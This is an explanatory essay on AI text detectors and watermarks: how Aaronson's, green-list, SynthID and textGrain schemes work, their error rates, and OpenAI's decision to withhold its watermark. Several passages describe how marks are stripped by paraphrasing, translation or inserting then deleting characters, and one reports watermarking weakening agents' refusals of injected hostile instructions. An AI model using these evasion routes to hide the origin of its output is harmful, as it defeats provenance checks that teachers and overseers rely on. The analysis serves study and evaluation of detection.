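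According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model behind its product. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy. On non-academic text, the students' published results show that the model was at most 74.5% accurate and caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

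The FTC's press release calls the 53% figure the accuracy rate and says that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint supports a narrower criticism, because the 53.2% is the share of AI text that the tool detected. A tool can miss nearly half of all AI text and still rarely flag human writing. If both figures came from the same test, and half of its texts were human, the false positive rate would have been about 4%. The tool would still have fallen far short of what Workado advertised, but its main fault would have been missing AI text rather than flagging human writing.

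Workado advertised its AI detector's false positives as a selling point, and sold the same customers a way to evade detection. Its website boasted that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic", and offered a paraphrasing tool to fix the problem. A later advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

The order, which the FTC later made final, bars Workado from making claims about how well its text, image or video detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, as set out in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). None of the order's nine provisions requires a payment or sets a minimum accuracy, so Workado may keep selling a poor detector if it describes the detector honestly.

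Other vendors' accuracy figures can be true without showing how often their tools flag human writing as AI-generated. Turnitin advertises accuracy of 96% or higher, depending on the text. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI essays, 96% accuracy is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 8%, and a student facing an accusation needs to know the actual rate. Independent tests support some vendors' claims, with very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth withdrew part of an earlier criticism after consulting independent computer scientists, and now accepts that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-written text. He still doesn't trust companies' own error rates to show how their tools perform in ordinary use.

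### The cost of having no good detector

Cheating that nobody detects also harms honest students. In the most recent admissions cycle in the master's program study, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used it. When researchers at the University of Reading mixed ChatGPT's answers with real exam scripts, markers almost never suspected them and gave them grades as good as the students' or better, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that avoiding false accusations is essential, but that letting students learn that they can get top grades this way would be "very counterproductive".

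Teachers have therefore looked for tools whether or not AI developers supplied them. In a 2024 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, two thirds of American teachers said they regularly used detectors. This supports a serious argument against withholding a good detector, which is that teachers will use something else that may be worse. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only tool in their test that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Teachers can't easily find this out for themselves. Jabarian told the Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* podcast that detection companies' websites all claim about 99% success, and that people can tell them apart only with a benchmark like his.

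People also accuse each other without any software. The master's program did not screen its essays, but its admissions officers suspected that some were AI-written. When five of them judged a mixed set of essays, about a third of the ones they thought were probably AI-written were human, according to GPTZero's labels. They also gave lower scores to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality and whether AI had written them. An honest applicant whose style resembles a chatbot's can lose marks this way without knowing it, and so have no chance to appeal.

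The strength of this argument for releasing a particular tool depends on what teachers would use instead. It was a poor argument for releasing OpenAI's 2023 classifier, which was error-prone but carried the authority of ChatGPT's maker. An accurate watermark detector has a better case, though a teacher who got a negative result from it would still be tempted to try a general classifier, in case the essay came from another company's AI.

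### When the detector is right and the accusation is unfair

A watermark can lead to an unjust accusation even when the detector is correct. Anthropic acknowledges that a mark may appear when someone has used Claude only to proofread, format or translate their own writing, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the detector may correctly find the mark, but a teacher may wrongly conclude that Claude did the student's work. Such cases are not false positives, so making the detector more accurate would not prevent them.

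Classifiers also flag human writing that a chatbot has polished. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that 97 to 100% of a set of human-written letters passed as human, but detectors flagged 75 to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. A student accused because of a classifier can reply that classifiers are known to make mistakes. That reply is much weaker against a watermark, because chance matches are rare. Having a chatbot enrich the vocabulary, which worked for the TOEFL essays in 2023, would now put a watermark in them if the chatbot were Claude.

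Whether the accusation is unfair depends on the institution's rules. The master's program made applicants declare that they had received no prohibited translation help, and Australian Catholic University counts unauthorized AI translation as misconduct. A watermark in a translated essay would be relevant evidence at either institution, but at a university that allows translation it would show only that the student had done something permitted. Karr and colleagues recommend considering any flag alongside drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. The Polish student's original draft would probably settle the matter if the student had kept it and someone on the panel could read it.

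## How does a text watermark work, and how often does it fail?

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate program, the sampler, picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The model then repeats the process with the new token added to the text. The randomness hardly matters when one token has nearly all the probability. In Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the example is "Berlin" after the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which the sampler almost always picks. But when "grey" and "overcast" are about equally likely, the choice depends on the random number the sampler draws.

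A computer usually produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. To watermark text, the software computes a seed for each token from the secret key and the last few tokens (four, in Raschka's account of Claude's method). A detector that has the key can therefore recompute the numbers at every position in a finished text. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, as Puccetti (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission.

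### Three ways to use the key

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he devised a watermarking scheme in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, while on leave at OpenAI. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the formulas. The key gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the sampler chooses the token with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Here is an invented example for the word after "cold and".

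| Candidate | Probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

"Overcast" is chosen here, although "grey" was more likely, because the key happened to give it a high number. Over many steps, though, how often each token is chosen matches its probability. This is because choosing the largest *r*^(1/*p*) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(*r*)/*p*, which behaves like a random waiting time that is shorter, on average, for more likely tokens. The chance that a given token has the shortest waiting time is exactly *p*.

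To check a text, the detector adds up −ln(1 − *r*) for every token. In human writing the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 on average, so a 200-token passage scores about 200, typically give or take 14. In watermarked text the tokens tend to have high numbers, which add much more. A token with *r* = 0.95 adds 3.0, while one with *r* = 0.5 adds 0.7.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green-list method in 2023. At each step, the sampler uses the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before softmax. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance and only "grey" is green. A bonus of 2 raises the chance of "grey" to 88%. If the lists are of equal size, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green, so the detector only has to count green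 tokens and check for an excess.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's watermark adapts, chooses each token through a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The sampler draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, often drawing the same token more than once. For each round, the key assigns every token a 0 or a 1. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher number advances, and a coin toss settles ties. Eight candidates need three rounds. A token with a 94% probability fills nearly every place in the draw, so it usually wins whatever its numbers are. The detector averages the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a text. This average should be one half for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text.

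### What it means to preserve the model's probabilities

Developers say that some of these schemes leave the model's word probabilities unchanged, which is true on average over all possible keys but not under any single key. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's report on its method, textGrain, gives an example in an interview with a Chinese newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). In the example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%.

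Aaronson's scheme preserves the probabilities in this sense, as does SynthID-Text in its "non-distortionary" setting. SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" setting, which gives a stronger signal but changes the probabilities. The green-list method changes them too. For example, if "Berlin" has a 99.9% chance of being the next word and one wrong answer has 0.1%, a bonus of 2 raises the wrong answer's chance to about 0.7% when it is green and "Berlin" is red. In the opposite case, the wrong answer's chance falls, but by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to offset the rise. If each word is equally likely to be red or green, the wrong answer's average chance more than doubles, to about 0.24%.

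Even a scheme that preserves the probabilities reduces variety across responses. Aaronson's rule always picks the same token when the key and the preceding words are the same, so a user who asks for a café name ten times in the same words gets the same answer each time. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe the guarantee that probabilities are preserved as applying to a single response, since repeated responses to one prompt become more alike.

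Newer schemes are meant to limit this loss. OpenAI's textGrain sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to shift probability between them, up to a cap called an entropy budget. Entropy measures how much choice the model has at each step, and the cap limits how much of that choice the key can use, leaving the rest random. The French AI company Mistral takes another approach in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026. Its scheme uses Aaronson's rule but picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

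### Why short passages fail

The green-list test shows how length affects detection. If a text has *T* tokens, *g* of them green, and the green list makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the watermark makes 60% of tokens green.

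| Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | Chance that unmarked text scores this high | Marked passages caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 1.41 | about 8% | about 16% |
| 100 | 60 | 2.00 | about 2% | about 38% |
| 200 | 120 | 2.83 | about 0.2% | about 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 4.00 | about 0.003% | about 95% |

Every row has the same proportion of green tokens, but 30 out of 50 could easily be luck, while 240 out of 400 would be very unlikely by chance. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so doubling *z* takes a passage four times as long. The last column accounts for the possibility that a marked passage has fewer than 60% green tokens by chance, and assumes that each token is green independently of the others.

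At 200 tokens, raising the *z* cutoff to lower the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the share of marked passages caught from about 70% to 40%. Puccetti's worked example uses a much stricter cutoff of *z* = 4. A watermarked passage with 72 green tokens out of 100 scored 4.4, above the cutoff, while an unmarked one with 51 out of 91 scored 1.15. A passage with 60% green tokens would need to be about 400 tokens long to reach the cutoff.

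The same test works for SynthID-Text. With one tournament round, it is identical to the green-list test, and with more rounds it gets more evidence from each token. The developer chooses the false positive rate for any of these schemes, which is an advantage over a classifier, whose errors depend on how closely people's writing resembles a machine's.

The chosen rate holds only if the numbers from the key behave like independent coin tosses. According to Blopig, they don't in repetitive text such as tables, citation lists and standard methods sections, where the same few words keep producing the same numbers. A detector can discount repeats, as Google's does, but only tests on real writing will show whether this is enough. Blopig also says that a model trained on a lot of Claude's output might pick up a faint version of the watermark, but nobody has measured how large that effect would be.

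### Why facts and code carry little signal

A watermark can also fail in a long passage if the model had little choice about what to write. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached the word *Principia*. Only "Mathematica" is right as the next word, so the key can't affect the choice.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) quantify this for a related scheme in which the model chooses between two options at each step. Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average, while marked text averages 1 + ln(2) × *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the choice in bits. A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 1.69. A choice in which one option has a 99% chance has an entropy of only 0.08 bits and scores 1.06. Its margin over unmarked text is about twelve times smaller, and because confidence grows with the square root of length, the detector would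 need roughly 150 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence.

Code is the most important practical case, since changing one term can break a program. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact, although comments in the code can carry it because they are ordinary prose. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on 364 programming problems and found that its detector did barely better than chance. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would have scored the marked one higher about 55 to 57% of the time. Between 25 and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most of the programs were also short, which made the watermark harder to detect.

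### How often detectors miss marked text

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures for a watermark in commercial use. On its psychology passages, textGrain's detection rate was about 80% at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. According to Rijo, OpenAI reported "substantially lower" rates for subjects such as mathematics, which allow less freedom in wording. The table compares these results with two others.

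| Watermark | Text tested | False positive rate | Length in tokens | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, tested by OpenAI | Psychology | 1% | 200 | about 80% |
| textGrain, tested by OpenAI | Psychology | 1% | 400 | about 95% |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | Answers to open-ended questions | 1% | 200 | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version, tested by Nemecek and colleagues | Answers to open-ended questions | 1% | 400 | 56–59% |
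| Keyrings, tested by Mistral | Outputs of the model ML4 | 0.1% | 256 | 91–95% |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, subjects and detectors all differed. Nemecek and colleagues used two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the simplest kind of detector, although Google also supplies a trainable one. Their figures probably understate what Google or Anthropic can do with their own systems, but no outsider can check this. Anthropic's explanation of its watermark contains no detection rates.

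The companies' own comparisons don't settle which method is best either. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but according to Rijo it published no figures. Mistral says its method beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain when it set all three to reduce variety by the same amount. Each company reports that its own method did at least as well as the others, so a comparison by someone without a competing product would be stronger evidence. Mistral's result is still striking because it uses a false positive rate one-tenth of OpenAI's on passages of only about 190 words.

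On unaltered prose, watermarks do not clearly catch more than the best classifiers, but they are more stable when models change. Even the classifier Pangram can miss most of the text from a new model whose vocabulary has changed. A watermark depends on a key rather than the model's style, so it remains recognizable with a new model, although a model with less freedom of wording would still weaken it.

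Language also affects how well a watermark works. Li told the Chinese newspaper that textGrain's English settings would need to be retuned for Chinese. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations across 11 languages in which both detection and text quality varied.

### What editing does to the mark

Any rewriting weakens a watermark, because the new words were not chosen using the key. In OpenAI's test on 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% of the passages before any editing. 樊 reports that the rate fell to 66% when a tenth of the words had changed and to 17% when a quarter had.

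The fall is steep because each token's number depends on the tokens just before it, so changing one token also spoils the evidence from the tokens right after it. If the key used the two preceding tokens, random changes to 10% of a text would leave about 73% of its positions intact, and changes to 25% would leave about 42%. A detection rate that started at 92% would then fall to around 65% and 23%, which is not far from what OpenAI measured. The fixed cutoff also makes the fall steeper, because a passage that scores just below it counts as a miss.

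Anthropic says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely". This may well be true, since traces can survive in the unedited words, but they are useful only if the detector can distinguish them from chance. OpenAI's figures are for a different method, but they suggest that an ordinary round of revision can make a detector likely to miss text it would probably have caught before.

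Some research has found watermarks to be much more resilient. Puccetti describes two sampling methods that could still identify marked text from as few as 35 tokens after random edits had replaced up to half of them. The original research also found that this result depended heavily on how freely the text could be worded, so it is little evidence of how well the methods work on factual text or code.

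In theory, textGrain should cope less well with heavy editing than Aaronson's scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, suppose that a text has *n* tokens, that a share of about *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark after editing, and that the model's freedom at each step is about *n*^(−*q*). In very long texts, a detector can find textGrain only if *p* + *q* is less than 1/2, but can find Aaronson's mark whenever 2*p* + *q* is less than 1. If *q* is 0.2, *p* must be below 0.3 for textGrain and below 0.4 for Aaronson's scheme. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mark would need to survive in more than about 6% of tokens for textGrain and 2.5% for Aaronson's scheme, though the theory ignores constant factors that matter at any real length. The paper also constructs an example with the same loss of entropy that remains detectable where textGrain does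 not, so the entropy cap alone does not explain textGrain's weakness.

If a watermark can survive editing, someone can change a few words in a marked passage so that it means something harmful, and leave the mark in place. The detector will correctly report that the developer's model was involved, and a reader may blame the model for a sentence it didn't write. Puccetti treats this as a general conflict, because the more editing a mark can survive, the easier it is to attribute altered text to the wrong source.

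A detector also cannot measure how much of a mixed text came from AI. A signal might be weak because a person wrote most of the passage, someone revised an AI draft, or the subject gave the model few words to choose from. Google's detector partly allows for this by returning "uncertain" as a third possible result.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Many users objected to Anthropic's announcement, arguing that a model influenced by a secret key can't be choosing the best word. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this "the precision problem" in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All About Writing* accuses the companies of treating words as interchangeable.

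The objection has some merit against a green-list watermark, because that method makes less suitable words more likely. It is much weaker against the kind of watermark Claude has, because a chatbot already picks each word at random from those it rates as suitable, and the watermark replaces one random draw with another. Removing the watermark wouldn't satisfy a writer who thinks "grey" and "overcast" are never interchangeable, because the chatbot would still choose between them at random.

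In the largest test of what users notice, Google watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from nearly 20 million responses. Anthropic, which cites the study, says there was no statistically significant difference, and that human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the live comparison itself, reported only overall results, and used the setting that preserves probabilities, which should in theory leave quality unchanged. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reveal a general decline in the prose, but might miss a slight loss of rhythm or precision.

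The other companies offer less evidence. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. OpenAI tested its Astra model on several benchmarks and found no practically meaningful drop in performance. Benchmarks mostly check whether answers are right, so OpenAI's result is better evidence about accuracy than about style.

Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text. They had two models answer 500 prompts with and without the watermark, then generated a second unmarked set from a different random seed to see how much answers ordinarily vary. An AI judge that didn't know which answer was marked preferred the watermarked one 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other, counting ties as half. Perplexity fell by 0.3% for both models, and the watermark changed the prose no more than a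 new seed did.

Their results for code were less clear. With Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unmarked ones. With Llama, the rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. In *The Provenance Tax*, the security company Lasso Security reports more worrying effects from tests of SynthID-Text on six models acting as agents. The watermark changed how often the models used software tools correctly, and it weakened their refusals when text they were processing contained hostile instructions. Some models' behavior changed more with the watermark than when the researchers adjusted the temperature, the setting for how random a model's choices are.

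Lasso sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the result isn't implausible. A scheme that preserves probabilities on average can still change what a model does in a particular case, and changing one token matters far more in a command than in an essay. A consistent decline would be harder to reconcile with the theory. Developers who sell agents should test for such a decline directly, since ratings of chat responses can't rule it out.

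Two of the academics who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice have also rejected the claim that watermarks harm writing. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said that quality suffers only in texts under 200 tokens, a threshold set after discussion with the major providers, and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Both were defending rules they had helped to write. In a scheme that preserves probabilities, a short text is no worse than a long one, but its watermark is harder to detect. Quality would suffer if a developer strengthened the watermark to make it detectable in short texts, which may be what Bontcheva meant.

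Puccetti's study, completed before Claude's watermark appeared, also concludes that marking methods don't significantly lower text quality. The evidence on ordinary prose is therefore against the critics, although nearly all of it concerns methods in general or comes from the companies themselves. Nemecek and colleagues say that a developer could settle the question for its own product by releasing matched outputs from the same model with the watermark on and off. No company had done so when they wrote in September 2026.

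## Why did OpenAI keep a working text watermark unreleased?

Aaronson worked out his watermarking scheme in the autumn of 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner of OpenAI implemented and tested it, as Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. At the end of 2022, Aaronson said that OpenAI would present the work in more detail within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). No presentation followed. On 4 August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year and that its staff had been arguing about it for about two years.

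### What the Journal reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and on internal documents it had seen. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the main passages. One source said releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button". Employees had wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their desire to attract and keep users. The Decoder adds that they last discussed the watermark in early June 2024, when they decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

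OpenAI responded the same day by updating a blog post from May. It confirmed that it had developed a text watermark, described it as "highly accurate", and said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. However, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and unpublished documents for its claim that the tool had been ready for a year and for its accounts of the June discussion and the internal disagreement.

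The best-known figure from those documents is that the watermark was 99.9% effective, but this applied "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". The published extracts don't specify how much text is enough or how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) took the figure to mean that the tool caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. It may instead describe how sure a positive result was, since Aaronson says his scheme would let someone with the key identify a ChatGPT document with more than 99.9% confidence. Most watermarks can reach that level given enough unedited prose. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would have performed on a two-page essay that a student had revised.

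### The two surveys of April 2023

Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes the Journal's paragraph on OpenAI's surveys as the key to the company's decision. In April 2023, a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69% expected cheating detection technology to lead to false accusations of using AI, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival product did not.

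People who repeat the last result often leave out the condition about a rival. Even the Journal's opening, which OODA Loop reproduces, said only that the technology would turn off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users. BGR's introduction went further, reporting that about a third would stop using the chatbot. The users had said only that they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. None of the published extracts gives the share who would have cut back if every chatbot had watermarked its text.

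The two surveys had different questions and different respondents, so their results don't contradict each other. Someone can support detecting AI text in general without wanting it applied to their own. Neither result is a forecast of lost revenue, because people often don't do what they say they would in a survey, and "less" use might mean anything from one fewer essay a month to almost no use at all.

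The users' fear of false accusations was reasonable in April 2023, when OpenAI's error-prone classifier was still online. A watermark detector can have a far lower false positive rate, but most users had no reason to know that.

OpenAI hasn't published the results of either survey. In its case study for Partnership on AI, OpenAI (2024) mentions its 2023 poll in nine countries, which may be the worldwide survey that the Journal described. The case study doesn't mention the survey of users.

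### OpenAI's stated reasons

In its update of 4 August, OpenAI gave objections to the text watermark but did not mention losing users. Most of these objections also applied to images, which OpenAI was already marking.

The main objection was that people could remove the watermark. OpenAI said the watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing, but not translation or rewording by another AI model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters. This works because the detector recomputes the key's numbers from the preceding tokens, which the deletion changes. OpenAI concluded that the watermark was "trivial" for bad actors to get around.

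Later research supports OpenAI's factual claims. Nemecek and colleagues report that rewriting by a second model greatly weakens this kind of watermark and that translation removes it. But a watermark can still catch people who don't bother to remove it. Aaronson made this point about students in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), saying that "most academic cheaters are pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work".

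A university can also use a removable mark to estimate how much AI text it receives, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* considers the best use of text watermarks. Suppose a detector catches 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it flags 168 essays out of 1,000, the share written by the marked model is about (0.168 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 20%. If editing had halved the detection rate without the university's knowledge, the detector would flag only 88 essays from the same batch, and the university would estimate about 10%. The estimate would be far too low, but the error would not lead to an accusation against any student.

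OpenAI added content credentials to every DALL·E 3 image in early 2024, even though they were easy to remove. The case study acknowledges that even unsophisticated users can strip a picture's metadata, and that image watermarks are also fairly easy to evade. OpenAI argued that people could remove the credentials but could not easily fake them. A text watermark offers less protection against forgery, since anyone who obtains the key can fake the mark.

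OpenAI also worried about the total number of false positives. Even a low rate produces many wrong flags when a detector checks enough text. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company running a text watermark has published the figures needed to judge how serious the problem is in practice. But wrong flags come from running a detector, so the objection supports restricting the detector or requiring stronger evidence before it flags a text, rather than leaving the text unmarked. Three months earlier, OpenAI had invited researchers to test an image classifier that wrongly tagged up to about 0.5% of pictures not made by AI.

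The objection most specific to text was that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. News reports tended to conflate this with the known bias of classifiers against those writers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* says the watermark might be biased against non-native writers "as we've seen with other AI detectors". Nemecek and colleagues point out that the evidence of classifier bias doesn't directly apply to watermarks, because a watermark detector checks for the effects of a key rather than a writing style.

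OpenAI instead seems to have been concerned that readers could draw unfair conclusions from correct detections, most often about people who need ChatGPT to correct their English. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Position*. It is plausible, but OpenAI said only that its "research suggests" such an effect and didn't publish the research. No developer has since reported how its text watermark affects different groups of users, so the concern remains untested.

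In a statement that Gizmodo prints in full, a spokesperson also said OpenAI considered its deliberate approach necessary partly because of the watermark's "likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". The spokesperson didn't specify that impact, which could mean pressure on other developers to follow, or schools relying on a tool that covers only ChatGPT. The reason is too vague to test, and it would apply to images as well.

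Finally, OpenAI said its teams had put audio and visual content first because it carried higher risks. That explains how the company divided its researchers' time, but it is a weaker explanation for holding back the text watermark if, as the Journal's sources said, the tool was already finished.

OpenAI did have a recent reason to be cautious about text in particular. Its case study says that it withdrew its 2023 classifier both because accuracy was low and because it worried that people would rely on the tool for "consequential decisions", even though it had stated the limits clearly. OpenAI concluded that people may ignore a tool's limits and become falsely confident in its results. A more accurate tool from OpenAI could have made them even more confident.

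So the stated reasons were probably sincere, but they don't fully explain the decision. Some of the evidence that commercial worries mattered more comes from a named insider, Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, though not in its leadership, and wanted the company to use his scheme. He wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI's leadership had decided against the watermark, "worried mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor that didn't mark its text. In his talk the previous October, he had said that the company was worried about this "among other things". His account agrees with the Journal's, but he refers readers to the Journal for more, so the two may not be entirely independent.

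The commercial reason and the stated ones also overlap. Users who feared the stigma of a watermark might leave. The easiest way to evade a watermark on ChatGPT was to use another chatbot, in which case OpenAI would lose customers without helping teachers. Willison concluded that with several capable models on the market, watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage".

### The cost of marking alone

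"Every company is leery of doing this unilaterally," Aaronson told Axios. A simple game shows why each company might hold back even if all would gain from marking together. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to mark their text. Each cell gives what A earns, then what B earns, using invented numbers.

| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | 105, 105 | 95, 110 |
| A doesn't mark | 110, 95 | 100, 100 |

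If B doesn't mark its text, A earns 100 by not marking and 95 by marking. If B does, A earns 110 by not marking and 105 by marking. Either way, A earns 5 more by not marking, and B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both leave their text unmarked and earn 100 each, although each would earn 105 if both marked.

A penalty of more than 5 for not marking would make marking the better choice. With a penalty of 6, A would earn 95 by marking and 94 by not marking if B doesn't mark, or 105 and 104 if B does. Both developers would then mark and earn 105, and neither would pay the penalty. Aaronson hoped California would solve the problem this way, but its law covered audio and visual content and left out text.

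The penalty has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, A marks its text and earns 95 while B earns 110. Liu and colleagues doubt that regulation alone will lead to wide adoption, because some competitors work outside a regulator's reach and anyone can run an open model on their own computer.

The 30% result from OpenAI's survey supports the part of the game in which a developer loses by being the only one to mark its output, but it doesn't show whether both developers would gain by marking together. Both might gain if schools and publishers became more willing to accept AI tools whose output they could identify. But detection could also make people use AI less. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) models writers who choose how much to rely on a language model when a detector may penalize them. In the model, a detector never increases anyone's use if evasion is impossible,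 or if the net burden of getting under the detector's threshold grows the further above it the text starts.

If marking together earned each developer 98 instead of 105, the dilemma would disappear, because both would prefer a market without marks. A developer whose rival marked would gain 12 by not marking, so the penalty would have to exceed 12 to make marking more profitable whatever the rival did. The companies would have a reason to lobby against the rule, and the case for a law would depend on benefits to people outside the market, such as teachers.

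*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) focuses on those outsiders and points out that a developer may bear the cost of a watermark and any loss of quality without receiving its full social benefit. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) predicts that companies in this position will do the minimum, because having a watermark helps their reputation somewhat, but a robust one that outsiders can check exposes them to more risk.

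A developer can benefit from a watermark without making its detector public. Liu and colleagues suggest using the watermark to keep a model's output out of its successors' training data, because training on too much machine-generated text can degrade a model. Users would have little reason to object to this use. It is unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI considered it.

OpenAI's later conduct is consistent with the game. In October 2026, it extended marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". The old objection that rewording could defeat the watermark still applied, but leaving text unmarked in the EU now carried a legal risk that OpenAI's rivals shared. Limiting the marking to the EU is also consistent with OpenAI sincerely believing that text watermarks did more harm than good and using them only where the law called for them.

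### Why Google marked its text anyway

The main difficulty for this account is that Google released a text watermark despite knowing of the same weakness. On 14 May 2024, with no law requiring it, Google announced that it would watermark text from the Gemini app and website. The mark would be automatic, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024). Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) said that unidentified AI content could contribute to misinformation and phishing, and that a watermark would help people make informed decisions. It also admitted that thorough rewriting or translation could greatly reduce the detector's confidence, which was the main weakness OpenAI cited three months later.

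Google's watermark was less of a threat to its users. Aaronson says that people had to apply for the text detector and that Google was "stingy" with access, so the detector was of little use to professors who suspected their students. A student who handed in an essay from Gemini ran almost no extra risk of getting caught. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had discussed giving their detector to educators, or to outside companies that help schools identify AI-written work. The user survey had also asked about "cheating detection technology", the last thing many students would want in a chatbot.

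Losing chatbot users would also have hurt OpenAI more than Google, because OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT subscriptions while Google earned most of its money from advertising. Google already had a watermarking program for images and audio that it could extend to text. It also had less reason to fear complaints about quality, since its test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses had found no significant difference in users' ratings, though BGR reports that an internal OpenAI test also found no loss of quality from its watermark.

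*AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, a year after Google announced its text watermark. This is good evidence that a major chatbot can carry a text watermark and still attract a huge audience. The watermark may still have driven some users away, because nobody knows how many people would have used Gemini without it, and many users probably never heard of it.

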